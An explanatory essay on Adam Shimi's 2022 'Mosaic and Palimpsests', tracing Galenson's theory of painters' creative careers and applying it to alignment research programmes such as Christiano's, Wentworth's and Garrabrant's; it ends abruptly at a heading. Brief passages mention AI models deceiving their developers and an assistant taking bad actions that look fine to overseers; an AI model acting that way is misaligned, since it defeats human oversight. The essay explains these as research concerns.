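# Adam Shimi's "Mosaic and Palimpsests": two patterns of research and what they imply for AI alignment

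## Galenson's two kinds of innovator, and why Shimi took them up

Adam Shimi's essay *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (2022) describes two patterns that research can follow. In a mosaic, researchers fill in a structure they fixed at the start. In a palimpsest, they keep rewriting their earlier attempts. Shimi wrote for people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, but he took the idea from an economist's studies of painters.

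In 2022 Shimi led the epistemology work at Conjecture, a for-profit company in London that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded that spring to do alignment research. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) listed "history and philosophy of alignment" among its first research directions. This meant mapping the different approaches to alignment, translating between them, and revisiting ideas that the field had dropped too quickly. The epistemology team wanted to speed up alignment research by better understanding how researchers come to know things. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022), published a month before the essay on mosaics, described one way to do this, which was to keep a list of the field's difficulties in mind while reading the history of science and technology, and to try each new trick found there on every item.

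Shimi focused mainly on conceptual alignment research, which studies what it would take for advanced AI to do what people intend, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics. Researchers worked this way partly because the powerful systems at issue did not yet exist in 2022, so nobody could run experiments on them. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the shared assumptions and model solutions that guide a scientific field, and "normal science" to mean research that solves problems inside an accepted paradigm without questioning it.

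### Picasso and Cézanne

David Galenson, an economist at the University of Chicago, came to the study of creativity through a question about art prices. In the lecture *Old Masters and Young Geniuses*, which shares its main title with the book Shimi read, Galenson (2009) recalls that some artists' late paintings sold for more at auction than their early ones, while other artists' early paintings sold for more. He came to think that the difference in prices followed from a difference in how the artists worked.

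Galenson uses the term "conceptual innovator" for someone who plans towards a precise goal and tends to do their most important work young. Picasso is the model case. Over the winter of 1906–07 he filled sketchbooks with drawings for a single large canvas, *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, which he painted at 26. The art historian William Rubin counted more than 400 preparatory studies for it. The picture opened the way to Cubism, which shows what the painter knows about an object and not only what can be seen from one spot. Picasso lived to 91 and made thousands more paintings, changing style repeatedly, but in Galenson's judgement he never made another as important.

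An experimental innovator works by trial and error towards a vague goal and tends to do their best work late. Cézanne spent his last three decades trying to keep the bright natural colours of the Impressionists without giving up the depth and solidity of older painting. He called this goal "realization" but could not define it much more precisely. He painted Mont Sainte-Victoire dozens of times, often working on one canvas for months. A month before he died at 67, he wrote to a friend that he still did not know whether he would reach his goal. Younger artists, including Picasso, learned most from the paintings of those last years.

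The two ways of working also produce different bodies of work, which Galenson (2003), in *The Two Life Cycles of Human Creativity*, uses to explain why some of the greatest painters have no single celebrated picture, while some of the most celebrated pictures are by lesser painters. Someone who works from a plan can put a whole new idea into one canvas, as Seurat did at 27 with *Sunday Afternoon on the Island of the Grande Jatte*. Cézanne, Degas and Monet made many small changes over many canvases, so art historians disagree about which one to reproduce in textbooks.

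### How Galenson dates an artist's best work

All this depends on being able to say when a painter did their best work. In *Understanding Creativity*, Galenson (2010) counts artists as important when their innovations change what their successors do. Since this influence is hard to measure directly, he uses proxies.

The first measure is price. Galenson used auction sales from 1970 to 1997 to estimate how the price of a painting by Cézanne or Picasso varied with the artist's age when he made it, holding constant its size, its support (canvas or paper, for example) and the date of sale. Cézanne's curve peaks at 67 and Picasso's at 26. Galenson then counted illustrations in 33 English and 31 French art history textbooks. In both languages, the age with the most illustrations was again 67 for Cézanne and 26 for Picasso. Major retrospective exhibitions gave the same two ages. The agreement is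 striking, but the three measures are less independent than they look, because curators and wealthy collectors read art history too. Together they show that the art world has a settled opinion about when each man was at his best.

By the 2009 lecture Galenson had analysed more than 125 modern painters in this way, and he reports that nearly all of them fit. He lists twenty famous ones by their age in their most-reproduced year. The ten conceptual painters range from Duchamp and Jasper Johns at 25 to Matisse at 36, and the ten experimental ones start with Jackson Pollock at 38, with Cézanne the oldest. Only two years separate Matisse from Pollock, so the list looks more like a continuous range than two separate clusters.

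Galenson attributes conceptual innovators' early peak to habit. To have a radical idea, a painter must see the value of an extreme departure from existing practice, and people get worse at this as their habits of thought become fixed. Conceptual innovators can have new ideas at any age, but their most radical ones tend to come before they get used to the rules. Orson Welles, who directed his first film, *Citizen Kane*, at 26, said he got the nerve to make it from "sheer ignorance".

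Experience has the opposite effect on someone who works by trial and error. Each attempt adds a little skill and judgement, and these gains build up for as long as the artist keeps going. Cézanne thought that a painter could learn to express a feeling for nature only "through very long experience". Galenson finds both kinds of career among poets, novelists and film directors as well, and expects them in nearly every intellectual field. He argues that the age of peak creativity depends on the person, disagreeing with psychologists who held that it depends on the discipline, with poets peaking early and novelists late.

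To test the theory, Galenson has to classify each painter as conceptual or experimental and then see whether the classification predicts the age at which the painter peaked. In the 2010 paper, he says that classifying a painter is normally straightforward once the peak period and the nature of the innovation are known. This weakens the test, because someone who already knows that a painter peaked at 67 may find signs of trial and error more readily than someone who doesn't. Galenson also cites evidence unrelated to age, such as whether the artist painted from a model or made preparatory drawings, so the test still has some value. It would be better if the people classifying the painters did not know when each one peaked.

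### Objections from art economics

Other researchers have tested the link between method and age. In *Young Geniuses and Old Masters*, Galenson and Jensen (2001) had extended the theory to painters before the modern period, classing Masaccio and Raphael as conceptual and Michelangelo, Titian and Rembrandt as experimental. In *Creativity and Life Cycles of Artists*, Ginsburgh and Weyers (2006) found that old masters whose working methods count as conceptual did not peak early, as the theory says they should have. They also thought Galenson's categories were too restrictive in some cases.

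This is a problem for the theory because the argument from habit isn't specific to modern painters. Galenson makes a historical point, for another purpose, that might help. He argues that painters had to satisfy powerful patrons until the late nineteenth century, and that a competitive market rewarded conspicuous novelty only afterwards. A young painter with a radical plan in 1550 may not have been free to carry it out. That would preserve the mechanism, but the early peak would then depend on the market as well as the painter's mind. In his first auction study, Galenson had already given the market a role. He found that painters born before 1920 tended to do their most valuable work late and those born in the 1920s and 1930s early, and Galenson (2000), in *The Careers of Modern Artists*, attributes the shift partly to growing demand for contemporary American art.

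Hellmanzik (2009), in *Artistic styles*, tested modern painters on a larger scale, using auction results for 214 prominent artists born between 1850 and 1945. Hellmanzik grouped them by style and estimated a peak age for each group. The Post-Impressionists peaked in their early to mid-twenties and the Cubists in their early to mid-thirties. This result counts less against Galenson than the style labels suggest. Cézanne usually counts as a Post-Impressionist and Cubism is the great conceptual movement, but Cézanne, born in 1839, falls outside the sample. Hellmanzik's Post-Impressionists also include the Neo-Impressionists, the movement of Seurat, and Galenson himself classes Seurat as conceptual. The age curve for the Post-Impressionists was not statistically significant, and Hellmanzik warns that the estimated peak may be too low.

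Another comparison in the same results is harder to explain away, because the Abstract Expressionists peaked in their early to mid-thirties, as the Cubists did. Galenson's list gives peak ages of 54 for Mark Rothko and 48 for Willem de Kooning, both experimental, but 29 for Georges Braque and 26 for Picasso. Some of the discrepancy may come from the samples, because Galenson's ages are for a few of the most famous painters, while Hellmanzik pooled 22 Abstract Expressionists and 16 Cubists. Still, if method affected peak age as strongly as Galenson thinks, some of the difference between the groups should remain in the pooled results.

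Hellmanzik also grouped the artists by date of birth. The estimated peak age rose from 31 for those born between 1870 and 1889 to about 39 for those born in the next twenty years, then fell to about 30 for those born later. Hellmanzik suggests that the Second World War may have delayed the careers of the late-peaking generation, a cause unrelated to how they prepared their paintings.

Fabien Accominotti's *Creativity from Interaction* (2009), an article in the journal *Poetics*, argues that painters do their most creative work while they belong to an artistic movement, whatever their age. On this account, the peaks that Galenson reads as signs of individual method come from painters' interaction with one another. Hutter (2010) cites the article alongside Ginsburgh and Weyers in a review of Galenson's later book *Conceptual Revolutions in Twentieth-Century Art*.

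Galenson has answered this line of criticism, without naming any critic, in the HuffPost column *Artistic Innovation*. He writes that early collaboration has been almost a necessary condition for important modern art, but he calls it a profound mistake to conclude that groups innovate and individuals do not. Monet could not have developed in the same way without Renoir and Pissarro, yet the other Impressionists recognised him as their leader, and his paintings differ plainly from theirs. This argument is persuasive about who deserves the credit, but it does not address timing. A painter can still make a wholly personal contribution in the years when a movement is most active.

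A later study suggests that both sides may be partly right. Hellmanzik and Hodgson analysed auction prices for 272 modern artists, using a model with one age curve for all the artists and a separate curve for each of 20 movements, based on when its members made their paintings. The movement curves mattered for 14 of the 20. Prices for Dada and for Abstract Expressionism both peaked after the heyday that art historians give the movement, but the delay was shorter for the more conceptual Dadaists. Hellmanzik and Hodgson read this as a sign that conceptual artists work out the implications of a new stimulus sooner, though two movements are thin evidence for that. They say that their results need not conflict with Galenson's. On the whole, Galenson's description of two ways of working has held up better under criticism than his claim about the age that goes with each.

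### Why Shimi did not use the theory as it stood

Shimi's essay does not discuss the dispute over ages. After reading Galenson, Shimi wanted to know which kind of innovator alignment researchers were, Shimi included, and what that would imply for speeding up their work. The theory was awkward to apply for three reasons.

Galenson's distinction is tied to art. His conceptual painters express ideas, while his experimental painters record what they see. Shimi asks what that could mean for a mathematician or a conceptual alignment researcher, who works with ideas either way. Taken literally, the distinction would class nearly the whole field as conceptual, along with Picasso.

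Shimi's second complaint is that planning is hard to measure in research. Rubin could count the studies in Picasso's surviving sketchbooks, but research results come without such records, so a reader who has only the result cannot tell how much of it the researcher planned. Almost every researcher also does some preparatory work, so its presence does little to distinguish the two types. Shimi calls counting planning material Galenson's main measure for telling them apart. This is a little too simple, since Galenson also considers how precise the artist's goals were and whether the artist felt satisfied with the results. The complaint still stands, because those are no easier to judge from a finished proof.

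Finally, Galenson classifies people, and Shimi doubts that such classifications generalise, because people are too quirky. The essay offers Shimi's own work as a counterexample. That work is abstract, which sounds conceptual, but it proceeds by constant revision and doubt, which sounds like Cézanne. This complaint is more fundamental than the other two, because Galenson presents it as one of the main lessons of his research that the person matters more than the activity. Shimi drops that lesson but keeps the contrast between confident structure and hesitant iteration, applying it to the work researchers produce instead of to the researchers.

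## The July 2022 post: two shapes of research and the alignment work that fits them

Shimi applies Galenson's contrast to work rather than people. He defines a mosaic as a set of research works that all fit within a "simple, explicit, preordained structure", which can be as small as the assumptions behind one subproblem or as large as a whole paradigm. A palimpsest, named after the manuscripts that medieval monks wrote over, is a set of works that starts without a clear vision and proceeds by iteration. Each version refines, corrects or discards the one before, in an effort to capture the intuition that prompted the work.

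In practice, new research in a mosaic adds to earlier results and leaves them in place, whereas in a palimpsest it writes over them, and the earlier version becomes a draft.

Because the definitions apply to works, one person can produce both patterns. Shimi suggests in passing that mosaics may require palimpsests first, which is plausible, since somebody has to find a structure before anyone can fill it in.

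Shimi turned from the creative process to its outputs partly because outsiders cannot see how a researcher reached a result, but the terms "preordained" and "without clear initial vision" still describe what the researcher had in mind at the start. Two finished series of papers could look identical even if the researcher planned one from the start and found the structure of the other halfway through.

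### Who gets which label

To Shimi, the most obvious mosaic is the Sequences, a long series of essays on human reasoning and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in the late 2000s. The posts build on each other, often implicitly, and Shimi sees the same worldview in Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might take off, and in much later writing. This is good evidence that the work is coherent, but weaker evidence that Yudkowsky planned the structure in advance.

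John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions is another mosaic on the list. Wentworth studies whether some summaries of the physical world suit it so well that very different minds would arrive at the same concepts. Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization" defines an optimising system as a physical system that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed on the way.

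Two more mosaics come from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One is a theory of agents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of actions open to an agent, a set of possible environment states, and a function that gives the outcome of each pair. This is equivalent to a table with a row for each action and a column for each state. The same world has many frames, one for each way of dividing it into an agent and its surroundings, and the theory relates them to each other. For example, it can treat a company as a single agent and its sales department as a smaller agent inside it. Garrabrant's other mosaic, Finite Factored Sets, is a method for inferring which events came before others.

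Shimi puts most of Paul Christiano's work, which is about how people could oversee AI systems more capable than they are, on the palimpsest side. He also puts Stuart Armstrong's work there, much of which is about how an AI could learn human preferences and how to limit its side effects. Steven Byrnes's work on "brain-like AGI" is in the same group, and is about making an AI safe if it learns and chooses in roughly the way a human brain does. A footnote shows that Shimi also includes Evan Hubinger, who studies how a trained model might come to deceive its developers.

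Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism falls in between. Each of an ordinary Bayesian agent's hypotheses gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case. Shimi thinks most of the results fit cleanly into this structure, but Kosoy and a collaborator who posts as Diffractor seemed to reach many of them without planning to, and the aims could shift along the way.

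The mosaics on this list are mostly particular works, while the palimpsests are mostly people. Shimi noticed this and explained in another footnote that palimpsest-shaped research is harder to separate from the rest of an author's output. This explanation may be right, but it brings back the classification of people that Shimi wanted to avoid. The label can also depend on whether one classifies a single work or several together. Garrabrant published two formal theories in quick succession, each starting from fresh definitions. Each is a mosaic by itself, but a reader who treats them as one attempt to understand agency could reasonably see iteration.

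### How Finite Factored Sets builds on its definitions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed that statistics can often reveal which of several variables came first. His method starts from a list of variables, and a bad list can spoil the inference, as when a doctor has misidentified a symptom. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, set out to do without the list, starting instead with a finite set of possibilities and a probability for each. Any question about which possibility is the real one divides the set into groups, one for each answer. This division, called a partition, serves as a variable.

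For example, two coin tosses have four possible outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. "How did the first coin land?" is one partition of these outcomes, "How did the second coin land?" is another, and "Do the coins match?" is a third, with HH and TT in one group and HT and TH in the other.

A factorization is a collection of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that picking one group from each always leaves exactly one possibility. The two coins form a factorization, because knowing how each landed identifies a single possibility. Either coin paired with the match question also forms one. The only other factorization of a four-member set is a single partition that puts each possibility in its own group. The number of factorizations grows quickly for larger sets, except that a set with a prime number of members has only one. Garrabrant gives 1,681 for a set of eight, and was surprised that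 the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not include these counts.

The next definition is the history of a variable, which is the smallest set of factors needed to compute it. Everything about time follows from it:

- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also has something extra.

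If the two coins are the factors, each coin's history contains only itself, while the history of the match contains both coins. The coins are therefore orthogonal, and each comes strictly before the match. If the first coin and the match are the factors instead, the second coin comes after both.

Data can help to choose between these descriptions. The main theorem in Garrabrant's paper is that two variables are orthogonal given some condition exactly when they are independent given that condition in every probability distribution on the factored set. Suppose that both coins are biased and that the tosses turn out to be independent. Whether the coins match will then be correlated with each toss. Any factorization with the match as a factor would make the match independent of the other factor, so the data rule those factorizations out. The single-factor description can fit any data, but it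 makes the independence of the tosses a coincidence. Only the factorization into two coins explains the independence, and in that factorization the tosses come before the match. We can therefore infer this order without assuming beforehand that the coins are the basic variables.

The proof of that theorem builds on earlier results without changing any of them. To handle conditions, Garrabrant defines history for the case where part of the set is no longer possible. The new definition has almost the same wording as the old one, and he proves that the two agree when the whole set is still possible. Garrabrant, Leon Lang and four others have since extended the approach in "Factored space models", which an online survey of work on natural abstractions lists among the area's outputs.

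### How Christiano kept reworking one aim

Christiano's work developed differently. Its constant aim was to make an AI's behaviour depend on human judgement, even on questions that no one could judge unaided.

Christiano's early attempt used indirect normativity, which specifies a goal by describing a process that would work out what to value. In his process, a person would reflect in an idealised simulation with enormous amounts of time and computing power, and the AI would pursue whatever goal the person settled on. Nobody could run such a process, so the AI would have to reason about its outcome. The proposal also gave little guidance on training a real system.

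Amplification replaced the imaginary reflection with something developers could train. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI assistant, each handling a smaller part. Developers then train a new assistant to give the answers the whole team would have given, and repeat the cycle with the better assistant. But this helps only if the team can judge what the new assistant does. An assistant that knows something the team doesn't could take a bad action that looks fine to them. Universality was an attempt to define what would rule this out. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows everything the systems it oversees know.

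Shimi also counts Christiano's research method as a palimpsest. Christiano proposes an algorithm, looks for a plausible story in which it goes wrong, and revises the proposal. Shimi thinks this pattern helps explain why Christiano is hard to read. Most of his posts and papers do not give a complete, up-to-date account of his approach, and they go into details that matter only to readers who understand the earlier versions.

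This blurs the difference between building on earlier work and building over it. According to Shimi, the latest version makes little sense without the earlier ones, so a newcomer can't skip them as if they were merely drafts. Christiano discarded particular proposals but kept the lessons from their failures, and later work depended on those lessons.

### Do the labels describe the work?

Shimi first listed Byrnes's research as a mosaic. Byrnes found this funny and replied in a comment that he had been rewriting the same ideas since he became interested in neuroscience and AI, he hoped with fewer mistakes and better framings each time. He described his second post on neuroscience as a confused draft of material he had rewritten again about two months before the comment, and he expected to rewrite it in future. Shimi agreed and changed the label.

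Shimi's explanation of the mistake is more useful than the correction. Byrnes's agenda had looked like a mosaic because it seemed much more explicit and precise than Christiano's or Hubinger's. After the comment, Shimi thought Byrnes was unusually good at giving each iteration a clear structure. So work can have an explicit structure at any given moment and still be revised repeatedly over time, though the two definitions treat these traits as opposites.

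Shimi also applies the palimpsest label to Hubinger, but admits that "Risks from Learned Optimization", which Hubinger co-wrote, looks like a mosaic. The paper is about how training could produce a model that pursues a goal of its own. In the footnote, Shimi defends the label partly with what he learned from conversations with Hubinger rather than from the paper. He says that Hubinger iterates a lot and had changed his framing of several of the paper's points while still focusing on deception.

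Wentworth's process was just as untidy. In an update on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes six months of work in 2021. He planned to start with linear systems, where he could already compute abstractions, and extend the method to chaotic systems by approximating them as linear over small regions. This failed almost at once, because nobody can tell from a small region what information chaos will destroy. Wentworth went back to theory and found that information survives perfectly only when some quantity is exactly equal in two parts of a system. He wanted results about probabilistic systems, so he decided this was a dead end and dropped it. Two and a half months later, while lying on a couch looking at a diagram of nested boundaries in a system, he realised that the information shared with the centre cannot increase from one boundary to the next, so it must approach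 a limit. The condition at that limit was the one he had abandoned. It became the Telephone Theorem, which he called his most exciting result of the period.

Shimi's essay links to this update, so the detours were known. Shimi seems to have judged Wentworth mainly by the results and Hubinger mainly by the process. One possible reason appears in the reply to Byrnes, where Shimi says that Byrnes revises his views more than Wentworth or Yudkowsky do. That may be right, but it is again a judgement about researchers. Others can check the distinction only when it is applied to works, by seeing whether later papers keep or replace the earlier definitions.

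### What happened to the work after 2022

By that test, infra-Bayesianism has moved closer to a mosaic. In 2025 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proved bounds on how much an agent can lose while it learns, when each of its models links every decision to a set of probability distributions. The central object is the same as in Kosoy's first posts on the subject, though the settings have changed.

Byrnes did keep revising his introductory series on brain-like AGI. Two chapters dated May 2022 now link to a research plan that Wentworth published at the end of 2025, so Byrnes must have edited them more than three years after they first appeared. Adding a link may be a small change, but one would expect it from someone who treats published work as a draft.

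Christiano's later work fits its label best. Shortly before Shimi's essay, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, restated the problem behind universality as how to get a model to report what it knows, even when that differs from what a human observer would conclude. Late in 2022, Christiano and two colleagues turned to heuristic arguments, a way of estimating how a system will behave when nobody can prove how it will behave. The center kept working on them after Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The vocabulary changed each time, but the concern about what an AI knows and its overseers don't is recognisable throughout.

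Research on natural abstractions fits its label, mosaic, least well. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) says that for most systems, the information relevant "far away" is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, so a few numbers can summarise it. When Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed the research in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), they found many posts that each added a small piece to earlier ones, as a mosaic should. But they also found that Wentworth had stated most of the definitions and proofs only informally, so a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. They wrote formal proofs of some of the main results. In reply, Wentworth conceded that he had relied on intuitions from physics when he assumed that the relevant information would be low-dimensional, and that this assumption was arguably not true in general.

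The current definition, which mentions neither distance nor dimension, appears in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). In the paper's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must satisfy a condition called mediation: it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable will determine hers, whichever variable he uses.

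She can be sure of this exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that its value can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. It can be worked out from any one region of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated regions are independent of each other.

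X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, and everything X₁ and X₂ share passes through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines hers. In the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, because either one trivially accounts for what the two share. A guarantee that covers every choice Bob might make has to cover these, so each observable must determine Alice's variable by itself. Wentworth and Lorell prove that both halves still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare in practice.

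Even this definition replaced an earlier one. The forum version of *Natural Latents* describes the paper as an overhaul of one from the year before, which Wentworth and Lorell now call mediocre. The earlier paper used stochastic natural latents, for which each observable must carry all the available information about the hidden variable but need not determine its value. The newer, deterministic kind gives a cleaner guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell thought they could switch without losing generality because they had a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. They announced it under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a fatal flaw in it.

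The theorems about Alice and Bob still held, since none of them depended on the missing result. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell filled the gap with a computer-checked proof. It shows that the errors of the best deterministic latent are at most 1,771 times those of any stochastic one. Others soon lowered the bound to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is close to 2. This episode does look like a mosaic, since one result was lost and replaced while the results around it held.

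In 2021 Wentworth felt very close to a program that could take a detailed simulation of a system and return its natural abstractions. In *The Plan* (2025), he calls natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but says his main focus has moved to finding the next. The theory specifies what information must pass between the parts of a system, but offers much less on how to represent that information or what laws it obeys. Wentworth describes the search for the missing pieces as "wide open, very exploratory", and does not yet know what they will look like. The natural latent theorems are still in place, but research that starts with such an open search is much closer to Shimi's definition of a palimpsest.

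## The argument against favouring mosaics, and the programme that taught it

Shimi thinks that alignment researchers undervalue the kind of open search that Wentworth now describes. He argues that mosaics make a better first impression ("mosaics just look cooler") because they present a ready-made way of seeing the world, while readers of a palimpsest find half-finished arguments and odd framings. He credits Galenson with noticing the same preference in art, business and science, where people celebrate masterpieces that arrive fully formed more than work that matures slowly.

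This preference leads researchers who are better suited to palimpsests to attempt mosaics. They feel inadequate when they fail, and if they publish a palimpsest anyway, the lack of response seems to confirm the feeling. The comments they do get are often misdirected, because critics treat the palimpsest as a mosaic and criticise it harshly for lacking a complete structure or clear narrative. Researchers then publish fewer palimpsests, and the field loses the debates and further versions that would have followed. Researchers also drop new ideas early, since almost no new idea begins with a robust structure.

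Shimi's main example is his own experience. He admired, and often envied, Flint's essay on optimisation, Wentworth's posts and Garrabrant's formalisms, and he wanted to write something equally clean and final. So he took on massive structured projects and worked under stress to complete them, before realising that none of the pieces fitted together. Looking back, he thought the bad fits were the interesting part, because they showed what was inadequate about the structure, but he had valued structure too much to notice this at the time.

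He found this ironic, because he had been urging other researchers to value such failures. He called a wrong or incomplete proposal a productive mistake if its failure taught something useful about the problem. He had explained the idea earlier that spring in Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He borrowed it from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimi would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he wanted more work on many of them. For example, he disagreed with how the Alignment Research Center had stated the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and with every proposed solution. He still valued the problem because people learned a lot from trying to solve it or explain why it was impossible.

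Writers of mosaics lose out as well, because they seldom get useful criticism. Shimi describes three ways in which readers react:

- Some invest the time to understand the mosaic, after which it shapes their thinking so thoroughly that they no longer notice its assumptions and find it obviously correct.
- Some see only the general shape, so they don't understand the work well enough to criticise it in detail.
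- Some find one of its assumptions ridiculous and deny that the work has any value.

Many authors present their mosaics confidently, which makes all three reactions stronger. Mosaics therefore polarise readers. This helps an author's status but makes it harder for the field to treat a mosaic as a productive mistake, keeping its insights and discarding its wrong assumptions.

### Exceptions and missing evidence

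Shimi presents no data for any of this. His only evidence that the bias is common is that he sees it in himself and in the people around him. Conjecture also published the essay on the Alignment Forum, a website where much of the field's conceptual work appears. Shimi concedes two large exceptions in the footnotes to that version.

The first is Christiano, who gets many readers, votes and comments despite writing palimpsests. Perhaps people persist with his difficult posts because they already trust him. If so, the bias mainly hurts newcomers, who have no reputation yet.

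The other exception is Yudkowsky. Shimi says that much alignment research rests on productive disagreement with Yudkowsky's original mosaic, with researchers accepting the core problem but rejecting or adapting key assumptions. This fourth reaction is missing from the list of three, and it was a response to Shimi's leading example of a mosaic. An explicit structure can also make criticism easier. Gillen and Harwood could find the fatal flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's result on natural latents because Wentworth and Lorell had stated a definite theorem and written out a proof.

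Palimpsests may also get little response for a simpler reason. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), published eight days after the essay on mosaics, Shimi says that even established researchers get little feedback on the Alignment Forum, and newcomers get almost none. An author who posts a palimpsest may hear nothing because of this general shortage, whatever readers think of the form.

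Part of the argument would be easy to test, because the forum publishes its vote counts. Someone could ask readers who cannot see the scores to sort a few hundred posts into mosaics and palimpsests, then compare the two groups' scores, allowing for how well known each author is. A few examples would not be enough, because posts of the same kind can score very differently. Shimi labels both his essay on mosaics and his post on what he calls unbounded atomic optimization as palimpsests. In the forum's list of posts that link to Conjecture's piece on productive mistakes, the essay has 39 points and the post has 75.

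### The case for legibility

Readers may also have good reasons to prefer mosaics. Someone who meets a new research agenda has to decide whether to spend weeks learning it, and a funder whether to pay for years of it. If the author has set out the assumptions and structure, both can see what the work depends on and where it might go wrong. A palimpsest that will eventually succeed can look for years much like one that is going nowhere. Shimi argues that many brilliant scientific ideas first looked like garbage, but a commenter on the productive mistakes post replied that a lot of garbage probably looked like garbage too, and asked whether the ideas that turned out well had shared any recognisable qualities at the time. Without an answer, a funder who wants to be more patient with unclear work has no way to decide which projects to support.

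Poor legibility can trouble authors too. In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) admits that his three-person team had so far failed to make its theory of impact clear to outside reviewers or to itself. That agenda, published in September, is labelled with one word, "Palimpsest". Conjecture as a whole had a similar problem, though the company and its critics disagreed about the diagnosis. In a late 2022 retrospective, the company concluded that it had put too much effort into legibility and polish, while outside critics in 2023 found many of its posts difficult to understand and evaluate.

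The conflict may be less severe than Shimi's terms make it sound, because an author can present each draft clearly and still revise it later, as Byrnes does. That should satisfy readers if they mainly reward clarity. Tidying a draft takes time and may make it harder to abandon, but these drawbacks are much smaller than those of forcing an unsettled idea into a permanent structure.

### What the essay recommends and leaves open

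Shimi considers it obvious that a field needs both patterns, so he does not ask everyone to switch to palimpsests. Researchers can use mosaics to do normal science on assumptions that have proved productive, and palimpsests to question those assumptions and clear up confusion around complex ideas. He allows that only one pattern might make sense in incredibly rare cases, but thinks no current field of science is such a case.

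Shimi mostly implies his practical advice, which is that researchers should work in the form that suits them and share their intermediate versions, and that critics should not demand a finished structure from work that has none yet. Beyond that, he says he doesn't know how to correct the bias. The forum's users had already been encouraging each other to post rougher work, but in his experience those who did got few extra votes or comments.

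Shimi expects the best ratio of mosaics to palimpsests to depend on how far a field has developed and how hard its problem is, but he gives no figure. He asks separately what the ratio should be when a field has very few people. The question is complicated by the possibility that some mosaics are essentially correct. Wentworth calls formulations that capture everything relevant about a concept "True Names", and researchers who had found one would not need to question it through palimpsests.

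How to write good palimpsests is another open problem. The standard advice is to have a clear thesis, a neat structure and a single idea, which suits mosaics much better than a record of changing views. Shimi's initial thoughts are that mosaics oversimplify, so someone should point out the complexity they left out, and that palimpsests get lost in detail, so someone should regularly bring them back to concrete applications.

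Rival mosaics also coexist badly. Shimi says that, like paradigms, they have a "jealous lover" quality, because each rests on assumptions that clash with the others'. A field would still benefit from exploring several sets of assumptions at once, but Shimi doesn't explain how to do this. Palimpsests can coexist more easily, but few people start them, partly because the field doesn't reward them and partly because iterating in a new direction often requires knowing a lot about earlier attempts. Shimi also leaves open which pattern most innovations in the history of science have followed.

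Shimi points out that if powerful AI is close, most people don't have time to mature as slowly as Galenson's experimental innovators did. Two months later, *Methodological Therapy* proposed one way to speed them up. Shimi's team had interviewed a handful of alignment researchers, including Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, about what slowed them down. The most frequent answer was running experiments, followed by formalising intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems. The last three are much of what it takes to turn a palimpsest into a mosaic. Shimi thought that none of these tasks was strictly necessary, so he did not conclude that researchers needed help doing them faster. Michael Faraday worked out the key principles of electromagnetism through experiments and pictures of lines of force, without formalising them. The team wanted to help researchers notice habits of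 method they no longer questioned, and to offer alternatives from the history of science. It also recognised that carelessly replacing a useful habit could slow research down.

In 2022 Shimi was working with timelines of 5 to 15 years, and late 2026 looks closer to the short end. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D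 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

AI might also help people to iterate faster, but so far it is less useful for the vaguer parts of research. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models. The models did worse on tasks that called for judgement than on coding, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that AI will speed up mosaics first. A language model can help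 to fill a gap in a proof, as it did for Lorell, because a computer can check the answer, but there is no such check for whether a new draft captures a vague intuition better than the last one.

### Refine

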